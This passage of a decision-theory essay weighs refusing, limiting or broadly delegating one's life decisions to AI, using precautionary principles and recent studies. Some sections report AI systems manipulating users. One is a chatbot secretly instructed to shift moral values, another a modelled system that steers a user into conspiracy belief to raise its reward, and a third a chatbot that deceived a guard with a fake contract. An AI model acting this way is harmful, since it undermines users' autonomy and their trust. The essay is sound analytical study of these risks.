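Steel's version of the principle deals with the case in which every option is forbidden. He first requires that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. He also requires the harm, the evidence and the remedy to be in proportion, by which he means that a principle must not recommend a precaution it also recommends against, and that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

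In the three-column example, refusing and limited delegation both protect the chooser from a score below 20, so she should choose whichever sacrifices less. Measured by expected utility, that is limited delegation unless *q* is above about 0.64. In the four-column example, she cannot refuse as a precaution against broad delegation, because the same principle is also a reason not to refuse.

If limited delegation also scores 15 in the fourth column, no precaution passes the test. Steel first fixes a safety target, then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that makes the principle consistent. Suppose the chance of the illness is 1 per cent and *q* is about 0.2. If she counts only threats with a chance of more than 1 per cent, she excludes broad delegation and may choose between refusing and limited delegation. If the illness had a 20 per cent chance and the autonomy function only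 1 per cent, the same standard would leave only broad delegation.

This seems a sensible way to break a deadlock, but it means that she stops treating a threat as a reason for precaution because taking it seriously would leave her without options, even though the threat is as real as before. She can still count the illness when she calculates expected utility, and probably should. Steel's procedure is also easier to follow with rough probabilities than with none, although she could instead use grades of evidence, such as a plausible mechanism, a few reported cases or a long-term study.

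Steel argues for taking precautions on the historical ground that delays in responding to environmental and health threats have often led to serious and lasting harm. When he examined supposed cases of excessive precaution, he found that often no regulation had followed, and most of the measures that did were mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. He thinks delay is the more common error because an influential party gains in the short term, while the harms are uncertain or distant.

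Broad delegation fits that pattern in one respect, because the provider gains at once and any harm to customers would take years to appear. But Steel's cases concern physical damage and don't show that people err in the same direction when they consider changing their values. A person who has put off having children because of vague fears, for example, may well have been too cautious.

### Peterson's incoherence argument

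*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) uses two theorems to argue that nobody can reasonably apply any version of the principle to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem explains that "fatal" only marks a cut-off in the argument, so a score below 20 can stand for a fatal outcome.

The stronger theorem has four premises. The first, the precautionary premise, is that if two options might each lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, one is sufficiently more likely to do so, and neither chance is negligible, a person should prefer the other. The second, the Archimedean condition, is that if an option becomes less likely to have a very good outcome and more likely to have a merely good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome will make up for this exactly. The third is that nobody should prefer an option to another that is at least as good whatever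 happens, and the fourth is that a person's preferences rank all the options consistently. Peterson shows that the four premises cannot all be true and concludes that the precautionary one is at fault.

A choice between two providers of broad delegation shows the source of the conflict. Suppose their systems affect people's values differently, so the chances of each final score also differ.

| Provider | Chance of 5 | Chance of 60 | Chance of 100 | Expected utility |
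|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 10% | 58.5 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 70% | 77 |

The precautionary premise requires the chooser to prefer A, because B is twice as likely to leave her with a score of 5. Someone willing to trade some risk of catastrophe for a much better chance of a good life may choose B, but she would then violate the premise.

One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that Peterson's premises assume the chooser can list the possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when she cannot. For example, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer among the possible effects of chlorofluorocarbons. This objection is strong for transformative choices if Steele and Stefánsson are right that such choices involve unawareness.

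Boyer-Kassem's second objection is to the Archimedean condition. The idea behind precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can compensate for them, so its advocates have already rejected such trade-offs. He therefore thinks it is no surprise that the two premises directly contradict each other. He also doubts that people can always weigh one kind of value against another, such as money against lives.

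Finally, he argues that the precautionary premise misrepresents the principle, because it compares options only by their most likely fatal outcome. In his example, a repair team must fix a leak at a nuclear plant in one of two ways. Suppose, for illustration, that one method kills the team in one scenario with a 20 per cent chance, and the other kills it in any of five scenarios with an 8 per cent chance each. The premise favours the second method, since 8 is less than 20, although the team is twice as likely to die. Grouping the five scenarios into one with a 40 per cent chance makes the premise favour the first method instead. A sensible principle should not depend on how people group the scenarios.

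### Stewart's generalisation

Peterson replied that his theorems could probably be extended to values that people cannot compare. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections. Stewart has since proved versions of both theorems that allow for such values and for deep uncertainty. His theorems assume only that any set of options the chooser faces contains at least one acceptable option. She need not have precise probabilities, be able to say which of any two events is more likely, or be able to rank her options.

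Stewart's second theorem uses only two conditions, which contradict each other. The first is a precautionary condition like Peterson's. If each of two options has exactly one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is more worthy of choice than the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely, then an option that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is unacceptable. The second condition is that there are two options with the same possible outcomes, only one of which is catastrophic and none of which is negligibly unlikely, where one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to the catastrophe but is still acceptable.

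Put like this, the theorem is almost obvious, since the second condition describes a counterexample to the first. But the conflict can arise even when the chooser has made no precise trade-off and has not ranked the providers. Suppose she cannot compare A and B, because she sees no way to weigh a greater chance of misery against a greater chance of a wonderful life. If she then considers both providers acceptable, she already violates the precautionary condition. So someone who wants to permit such choices cannot keep the principle by appealing to incommensurable values.

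Steel had objected to Peterson that any exact figure for how much extra benefit would offset a greater chance of catastrophe would be arbitrary. Stewart answers that his version does not need an exact offset. He also avoids the difficulty with the repair team by comparing the total likelihood of the catastrophic outcome across all the scenarios in which it occurs. He gives only a partial answer to the objection about unlisted outcomes. His list of possibilities may be provisional and vague, but he doubts that precaution has any interesting application if people cannot specify the relevant outcomes at all.

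The first theorem concerns a cruder principle, which excludes whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe and, if the likelihoods are equal, excludes neither. Suppose two options each have a 30 per cent chance of a score below 20. The first gives the chooser a 20 per cent chance of 15 and a 10 per cent chance of 5, and the second gives her a 10 per cent chance of 15 and a 20 per cent chance of 5. The crude principle permits both, but the first is plainly better. Stewart's other condition, that shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves an option, permits only the first. An advocate of the crude principle could avoid this result by dropping the clause about equal likelihoods, which the second theorem does not use.

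Neither theorem shows that a precautionary principle contradicts itself. A person may consistently hold that she should always take the option with a substantially lower chance of catastrophe, as long as she accepts the implications, including that she must choose provider A even if B's best outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 100. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two other formulations and similarly concludes that the principle is difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. He adds that what people make of this will depend on their other commitments.

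The theorems do not apply to the floor of 20, because it can leave the chooser with no acceptable option. If she could choose only between A and B, the floor would exclude both. She would then need a further rule to decide between them, and the theorems would apply to that rule. When a safe option is available, such as limited delegation in the four-column table, the floor selects it and she needs no further rule.

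Stewart suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second, as Levi does when he tests options for E-admissibility and then for security. Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that a person avoids catastrophe first and then maximises expected utility, much as she does with the floor. At a precise *q* of 0.2 in the original table, she delegates broadly under Stewart's order, because broad delegation alone has the highest expected utility and there is no tie for her to settle by precaution. Under the reverse order, she chooses limited delegation. Stewart notes that some people will dislike both orders, because they think a very large gain in safety is worth some loss of expected benefit, and a very large gain in expected benefit is worth some loss of safety.

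### Quiggin on incomplete models

Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, thinks the search for a precise precautionary decision rule is a mistake. Every formal model of a decision leaves something out. He argues that estimates from such models are generally too optimistic, and more so for problems people understand less well. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value will therefore favour options she understands poorly.

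One of his examples is a 1974 study of American nuclear safety, the Rasmussen report, which put the chance of a core meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island followed five years later. The researchers had considered that general kind of accident, but not the chain of problems, including operators' mistakes, that made it worse. In 1979, William Nordhaus used the overall record of accidents instead and estimated the risk of a fatal accident at about 2,000 per million reactor-years, compared with the report's estimate of 32.

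Quiggin therefore treats precaution as a burden of proof. People who propose a poorly understood innovation should have to show more than that it comes out best in a calculation. He compares this to engineering, where designers find the best solution, then add a safety margin based on experience. He does not think the burden should be proof beyond reasonable doubt, which would be close to maximin. In his view, maximin would suit environmental decisions only if nature were a malevolent opponent.

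The chooser could add a margin by deducting points from each option according to how poorly she understands it. If she deducted 5 from limited delegation and 20 from broad delegation at *q* = 0.2, the totals would be 50 for refusing, 57 for limited delegation and 45 for broad delegation. Broad delegation would still score higher than limited delegation if its deduction were less than 3 points larger. These deductions correct for mistakes she expects to find in her own estimates, unlike deductions a person might make because she dislikes novelty.

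Part of any margin may reflect what economists call option value, the advantage of keeping other choices open when a person may learn more later. Suppose a year of limited delegation would show her for certain which function she will hold. She could then go back to refusing (50), delegate either way under the mixed function (60) or delegate broadly under the results function (100). At *q* = 0.2, the expected utility is 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 74, leaving aside the first year itself, compared with 65 for delegating broadly at once. Unlike a deduction for ignorance, this advantage appears once she includes the later decision in her model. Refusing can also close off options, as it would if she had an illness that only early treatment could cure.

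Quiggin's claim about optimism is better supported for the risks of the system and a contract than for the change in her values. She could easily overlook ways the system might fail or a contract might trap her, and such surprises are usually unpleasant. But people can also be too pessimistic about their future values. Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father, for instance, had not expected to be happy. A large deduction for the system's possible failures therefore seems easier to justify than an equally large one for the change in what she will want.

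His argument also assumes that people understand the status quo better than the innovation. This is reasonable for someone who has made her own decisions for thirty years, but it is less clear when the status quo is itself changing. In Quiggin's climate example, restrictions on emissions are an innovation for companies that burn fossil fuels, but a doubling of carbon dioxide is an innovation for the atmosphere. Similarly, if employers, banks and hospitals came to expect everyone to use a delegate, nobody would have tried refusing under those conditions either, and a person who refused would have to add a margin for that as well.

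## What each rule says about refusing, limiting or permitting broad delegation to AI

The table gathers the verdicts from the earlier sections. The chooser's credence that she will come to hold the autonomy function, *q*, is 0.2 for rules that need a single value and 0.2 to 0.8 for rules that need a range. The mixed and results functions share the remaining credence equally.

| Rule | Choice | Change of input that would reverse it |
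|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Broad | *q* above about 0.26 (limited) or 0.64 (refuse) |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Limited | *q* below about 0.08 (broad) or above 0.35 (refuse) |
| E-admissibility | Any option | An upper limit for *q* below 0.64 rules out refusing |
| E-admissibility, then security | Refuse | An upper limit for *q* below 0.64 (limited) |
| Maxmin expected utility | Refuse | An upper limit for *q* below 0.64 (limited) |
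| Inertia | Present arrangement | An upper limit for *q* below 0.64 (from refusing to limited) |
| Maximin | Refuse | Adding the overlooked illness as a fourth column (limited) |
| Minimax regret | Limited | Halving the gaps in the autonomy column (broad) |
| Hurwicz's rule, *a* = 0.5 | Limited | *a* below about 0.29 (refuse) or above 0.58 (broad) |
| Cautious expected utility, applied to changes | Present arrangement | Moving every function most of the way towards the mixed one (from refusing to limited) |
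| Floor of 20, then expected utility | Limited | A floor of 5 or less (broad), or *q* above about 0.64 (refuse) |
| Expected utility with a safety margin of 5 for limited and 20 for broad | Limited | Margins less than 3 points apart (broad) |

Only expected utility selects broad delegation, by a margin of 3 points. Limited delegation is the most common choice, but that is weak support for it because several of the rules are designed to avoid low scores and all of them use the same invented numbers. Many of the reversals depend on *q*, the input that evidence could most plausibly settle.

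### Evidence on what AI use does to people's values

To estimate *q*, a researcher would have to follow people from before they delegated broadly until some years afterwards, and ask at each stage how much they valued running their own lives. The closest studies are shorter or are about something less than delegation.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closest to measuring values directly. In each of three rounds of this preregistered experiment, 200 adults read a dilemma, wrote advice about it and filled in a questionnaire on their values. In the second round, some of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns. Researchers on values usually count self-direction as a personal value, so the conversations may have moved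 people slightly towards the autonomy function. But a temporary effect is a poor guide to the effects of years of delegation.

The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot had secret instructions to shift people's moral judgements about half of a set of scenarios, and it made neutral conversation about the other half. The changes had grown when the researchers asked again 14 to 16 days later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) has the before-and-after design needed for the question about *q*. Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with a chatbot programmed to favour either duties or good consequences, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. These experiments show that a chatbot can change people's judgements when someone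 sets it up to do so. They leave open what ordinary delegation does, since a system that manages someone's insurance, for example, has no instructions to change her moral views.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, of 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude for their own purposes during one week of December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where the lead authors work. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user handing her moral judgements over to the assistant. Claude models rated the conversations, and on a test set more than 95 per cent of their ratings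 were within one severity level of a human's.

Severe potential was rare. The most common form, in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. A system with broad authority over someone's life would work mainly in the riskier areas, so the overall average probably understates the risk to that person.

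Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users had acted on the assistant's words in a way that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message it had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably become inauthentic. They warn against reading much into this, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation. A person whose values had changed would be the least likely to do that.

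In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. The assistant may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed individuals for longer, about a year on average. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters, and concludes that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with other people. However, well-being is not the same as values. Only 439 participants answered the second survey, and although the study corrects for this statistically, a correction can only partly make up for losing almost two-thirds of the sample.

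The evidence gives good reason to think that AI systems can change people's judgements, but hardly any reason to narrow the range for *q*. Nobody in these studies had delegated broadly, and none of the studies reports how many people ended up attached to running their own lives. A small study of the right kind could narrow the range. If a researcher followed a random sample of 100 people into broad delegation and found that half of them held something like the autonomy function, sampling error would leave the true share between about 0.4 and 0.6. Limited delegation has the highest expected utility throughout that range. The chooser would still have to ask whether she resembled the people in the sample, but given that range for *q*, the rules for credal sets would no longer disagree.

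### A capable delegate whose aims differ from hers

The table of scores assumes that the system works equally well whatever she asks of it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when a person should let an AI system decide for her if she is unsure how much it knows and how closely its aims match her own. Their answer depends on the accuracy of the system's beliefs, its alignment with her values, and its reach, meaning the options it has that she lacks.

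One of their examples shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain before he chooses. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her on average. But he values whatever is in the box either 4 points higher or 3 points lower than she does, with equal probability, so he is either too eager or too reluctant to open it. With these preferences, his decisions are worth about 1.92 to her on average. His extra knowledge does not quite make up for his different preferences, so she should decide for herself.

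A delegate's access to more options can outweigh both. In another example, Alice and Bob agree about everything, but she can come across only three kinds of box, while he can come across those and two more that always yield a gain. An average decision is worth about 0.67 to her if she makes it and 1.9 if he does, so she would do better by delegating even if he charged a fee of 1 each time. Wider access can also be a disadvantage, because a system with more options has more bad ones.

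Herrmann and colleagues contrast this with universal delegation, in which a person is willing to hand over any decision. They prove that this is rational only if, once she learned what the system believes and values, her preferences would match the system's. That amounts to near-perfect alignment. Delegating a particular kind of decision, or accepting delegation because it does better on average, requires much less.

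The theorem only partly supports limited over broad delegation, and it has more force for a cautious chooser than for a bold one. Its strict condition applies to someone who wants the system to do at least as well as she would in every possible decision. Someone who maximises expected utility needs it only to do better on average over the decisions she is likely to face, and a somewhat misaligned system might do that for most of her affairs.

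The account also leaves out the two features that make this choice unusual. Under it, the person's utility function stays fixed, so there is never any doubt about whose values the system should match. A payoff is also worth the same whoever secures it, whereas someone with the autonomy function loses something when a system decides for her, even if it chooses exactly as she would have, and no improvement in its alignment would remove that loss.

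### Advice that turns a range into a number

If the chooser has no good estimate of *q*, she may be tempted to ask an AI system for one. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that such advice can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty. A score or probability can lead her to think that the only uncertainty is which outcome will occur, when she may not yet know what those outcomes would mean to her.

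Ji builds on Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, drifting and converting. In converting, other people push a person into a new outlook. In Ji's view, AI systems can lead people to drift or convert while their choices still look free. His extreme case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised the poems, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist.

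In the delegation example, the chooser should refuse under maxmin expected utility if *q* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose an assistant tells her that four in five people like her are glad they delegated, and she adopts 0.2 as her credence. Because her probability is now precise, maxmin gives the same answer as expected utility, and she delegates broadly. If the assistant had no sound basis for its figure, she has moved from the most guarded arrangement to the least guarded without learning anything.

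Ji offers no evidence on how often people take such figures at face value, and a survey or a confident friend can mislead in the same way. Pettigrew's fine-graining also turns deep uncertainty into ordinary uncertainty, and it does no harm where the evidence supports the credences. The complaint seems fairest against unsupported confidence. Ji wants systems to state plainly what they cannot predict, and wants institutions to record the assumptions behind their recommendations and give people a way back when a recommended path fails.

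### The contented user

An AI system might change its user's values and leave her perfectly happy with the change. Suppose the chooser now holds the autonomy function and scores broad delegation at 5, but delegating broadly would reliably turn her into someone who scores it at 90. Refusal and limited delegation would leave her values as they are, and she scores refusal at 50 and limited delegation at 40.

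If she applies maximin only to her later selves, she compares scores of 50 for refusing, 40 for limiting and 90 for broad delegation, and chooses broad delegation. If she also counts her present self, the worst score for broad delegation falls to 5 and maximin selects refusing. A weighted sum of the two selves' scores makes the change less abrupt, and broad delegation ranks above refusing as long as her present self's weight is below about 0.47.

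This outcome can occur even if no one intends it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who can be in several states of mind, each with its own way of scoring what a system does, and the system's actions can move the person between them. In its example, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it makes him a believer who scores each further one at +100. A system that maximizes Bob's total score, using the standards he holds at each step, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

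Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system, and find a serious fault in each. If the system serves the values its user starts with, it may lock them in. If Bob began as a believer, for example, it would steer him back whenever he began to doubt. It may even make the user miserable, as in a case they adapt from Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to write poetry but he would hate a poet's life once he had it. If the system serves the values its user ends with, it is free to change them. They think the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards responses that people rate highly after reading them, resembles this objective.

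Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective lets the system act only if every self the person might become would prefer the result to what would happen if the system did nothing. In the contented-user case, this forbids broad delegation, because the chooser's present self prefers 50 over 5, and it forbids limited delegation too. But it would also forbid a system from encouraging Ullmann-Margalit's reluctant father to have a child. They accept that under this objective the system may often be unable to do anything.

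They also observe that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers but make the system's influence seem welcome. A rule that uses only scores must treat the two stories alike, so it cannot distinguish a good teacher from a manipulator. This bears on every rule in the opening table.

Asking the person afterwards does not settle the matter either. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, considers Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test, which allows steering someone's choice if she is happy about it once she knows how it happened. He imagines a man set against adopting a child, whose government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. The man adopts, comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad it did. The government passes the test, though hardly anyone would say it had respected his autonomy.

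Some evidence suggests that user satisfaction is unreliable in practice too. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Ratings were below average where users had come to regret acting on the assistant's words, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false. The researchers also tested a preference model of the kind developers use in training. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts written to invite disempowering replies, it selected disempowering replies about as often as random selection would. Training an assistant with this model would not have made the problem much worse, but would not have corrected it.

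The chooser's *q* may therefore depend on how the provider trained the system. If she learns that hardly any customers of a service still care about running their own lives, she has a reason to set *q* low, and expected utility would then favour broad delegation. She also has a reason to ask what made those customers stop caring. One sensible safeguard is to first rule out any arrangement that influences her values in ways she would object to now if she could see them, and then apply her decision rule to the remaining options.

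### When refusing goes badly

Refusing can also end in disaster, although it looks safe in the contented-user case. In the fourth column, the chooser has a serious illness that she would overlook if she refused. Since both options can go badly, partial delegation is a natural compromise to try.

| Option | Autonomy | Mixed | Results | Overlooked illness | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
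| Broad delegation | 5 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 5 |
| Half refuse, half broad | 27.5 | 55 | 75 | 35 | 27.5 |
| Limited delegation | 40 | 60 | 75 | 30 | 30 |

An even blend of refusing and broad delegation has a far better worst score than either option alone, because refusing does badly where broad delegation does well. Investors spread their money for the same reason. Limited delegation has a slightly better worst score than the even blend. A blend with about 43 per cent broad delegation would slightly beat limited delegation, with a worst score of about 30.4.

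It is less clear what the blend would be in real life. If the chooser tosses a coin to decide between refusing and delegating broadly, 27.5 is only an average. She will live one of the two lives, and may still end up with 0 or 5. If she instead hands over half of her decisions, the scores need not fall halfway. A system that sees half of her medical records may miss the illness, which would lower the fourth score from 35 to 0. If she keeps half of her decisions, she may feel that she still runs her life, in which case 27.5 is too low for the autonomy function, or she may spend her time correcting clashes between her choices and the system's. The example scores limited delegation separately because its scores can't be calculated from those of the other two options.

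Partial arrangements may also be unstable. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how people may gradually delegate more to an AI system, and check its work less, without noticing. This account is conceptual and has no data behind it. The transcripts that Sharma and colleagues studied support it only in part. When users handed over personal decisions, the most common pattern was steady delegation, with people returning for instructions at each new step, but in a substantial number of conversations they handed over more as the conversation went on. Each transcript covers a single conversation, so a drift over months would not show up.

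### When everyone else delegates

The example assumes that life without a delegate stays as it is. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults reported using AI every day. Using AI every day is far from delegating to it, but if banks and employers came to expect everyone to have an AI system acting for them, a person without one would find ordinary life harder.

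Suppose this lowers the score for refusing from 50 to 35 under all three functions, while the other scores stay the same. Limited delegation now scores higher than refusing in every column, even in its worst, where it leads 40 to 35, so no rule in the opening table would lead her to refuse. Any fall of more than 10 points would have the same effect. She has to keep measuring on the old scale, because if she followed the convention of resetting refusing to 50 each year, the loss would not appear in the table.

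A person with the autonomy function is then worse off, with 40 instead of 50, although she chose rationally and nobody forced her. An observer who saw millions of people delegate their decisions might conclude that they preferred the new arrangement to the old one, when many of them only preferred delegating to refusing under the new conditions.

As delegation spreads, those who wait can learn from people who delegated before them. That experience could narrow the range for *q*, as long as researchers ask the right people. The first to delegate will mostly be those who expected to like it, and dissatisfied users leave. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions*, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and a survey of current users would have missed them. Waiting therefore improves her information, but it may worsen the option she is trying to protect.

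### From one person's choice to a society's

When a government decides what kinds of delegation to allow, the three columns can represent different people instead of one person's possible selves. Suppose 20 per cent of a population has the autonomy function, 40 per cent the mixed function and 40 per cent the results function. Broad delegation for everyone gives an average score of 65. Letting people choose raises the average to 74 if each picks what suits her, because those with the autonomy function keep making their own decisions. People may also choose wrongly or change afterwards, so the policies differ in how bad a mistake can be.

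| Policy | Average score if everyone chooses what suits her | Lowest score after a mistaken choice |
|---|---|---|
| Allow any delegation | 74 | 5 |
| Allow only limited delegation | 64 | 40 |
| Allow none | 50 | 50 |

Harsanyi's objection to maximin is somewhat weaker here because the people who end up with a score of 5 exist and can complain, unlike the selves a person never becomes. But a ban takes 50 points from each person with the results function to protect others from a mistake that this person may be in no danger of making.

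It also matters whether people's outcomes are linked. Suppose a million people delegate broadly, each with her own one-in-five chance of ending up with the autonomy function. About 200,000 will score 5, and the average will almost certainly be close to 65. Now suppose instead that one system affects all its users alike, so there is a one-in-five chance that the whole million will score 5. The expected average is still 65, but the risk to society is as great as the risk to a single person. In the first case, a policymaker with the risk function *p*² who looked only at averages would prefer broad to limited delegation, by 65 to 62. In the second, she would prefer limited to broad, by 55.2 to 46.6. If her citizens shared her attitude to risk, each would prefer limited delegation for herself, so the policymaker would be overriding them in the first case. Mogensen's coin flip illustrates this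 dilemma.

The linked case is realistic if a few companies supply most of the systems. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that organisations which use commercial AI models for decisions also take on value judgements that they can neither inspect nor renegotiate. He tested a GPT model, a Claude model and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that gives a model its maker's intended values, on 20 business dilemmas with two options each. After that training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it, and the commercial models were at least as rigid. The training also changed how the models ranked whose interests should come first, but it did not make them neutral. Park studies companies, not households. Still, if most households used the same two or three systems, the same priorities would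 shape the affairs of people with very different values.

Some people are also less able than others to recover from a bad result. Ji points out that a well-supported person can treat an AI recommendation as one opinion among several, while someone with little money and no trusted adviser may have nothing else to go on, and loses more if it is wrong. Giving everyone with the autonomy function the same score of 5 hides this difference. A government could help people who want to leave a system without deciding for anyone how much to delegate.

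A policy can shape the values by which people later judge it. Citizens who came to care mainly about results under a government that promoted broad delegation would approve of that policy, and citizens who grew up prizing their independence under a ban would probably approve of the ban. Buchak's principle for choosing on behalf of others is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, which gives policymakers a default when they do not know what people will come to want. But even on her most cautious risk function, limited delegation was the best option at *q* = 0.2, so the principle does not by itself support a ban.

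### The best case for each policy

Refusing makes most sense for a pioneer who now holds the autonomy function. She has no predecessors, her range for *q* extends well above 0.64, and she gives her present values real weight because she suspects that the system would influence them. She also has reason to refuse limited delegation if she doubts that it would stay limited. At *q* = 0.5, limited delegation has an expected utility of 53.75 and broad delegation 42.5, so if her chance of drifting from limited to broad is more than one in three, limited delegation is worth less than the 50 she gets from refusing. The case for refusing weakens if she might overlook something serious, like the illness, or if life without a delegate is becoming harder every year. These reasons support only her own refusal. To justify forbidding others to delegate, she would need to show that their choices harm someone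 else, for example by making refusal impractical.

A chooser can justify limiting delegation without settling what she will become. Limited delegation has a tolerable score under every function in the example and in the illness case, and she can withdraw from it. Herrmann and colleagues add a reason unrelated to changing values, which is that a system with imperfect aims may still be worth using for particular kinds of decision where it knows more than she does. They also suggest treating repeated delegation as a way of learning which decisions to hand over, and warn that this works less well as the stakes rise, which again favours starting with small and revocable matters. However, a legal limit would disadvantage people who are confident that they care only about results. At *q* = 0.01, limited delegation has an expected utility about 12 points lower than broad delegation, and a person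 might reasonably resent that loss when the danger hardly applies to her.

Broad delegation is most attractive to someone who already holds the results function. She scores it at 100 now, most of her possible later selves agree with her, and she would not be relying on the system to change her mind. Permitting broad delegation is easier to defend than recommending it, because the average score is highest when people can choose, provided most of them know what suits them.

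The main weakness of broad delegation in the example is that it is hard to undo, and a society could make it easier. If the law required providers to hand back control on request, with usable records and help in taking decisions again, a person who found she held the autonomy function could leave and end up with a score of 45 instead of 5. Broad delegation would then have the highest expected utility for every value of *q* from 0.2 to 0.8. Minimax regret would also select it, as would risk-weighted expected utility at *q* = 0.2. Maximin would still select refusing, because its worst score is 50, compared with 45 for broad delegation. The figure of 45 may be optimistic, since a person who has made few decisions for years will be out of practice, and no regulation can restore a career she might have had. The right to leave also would not help the contented user, who would never want to use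 it.
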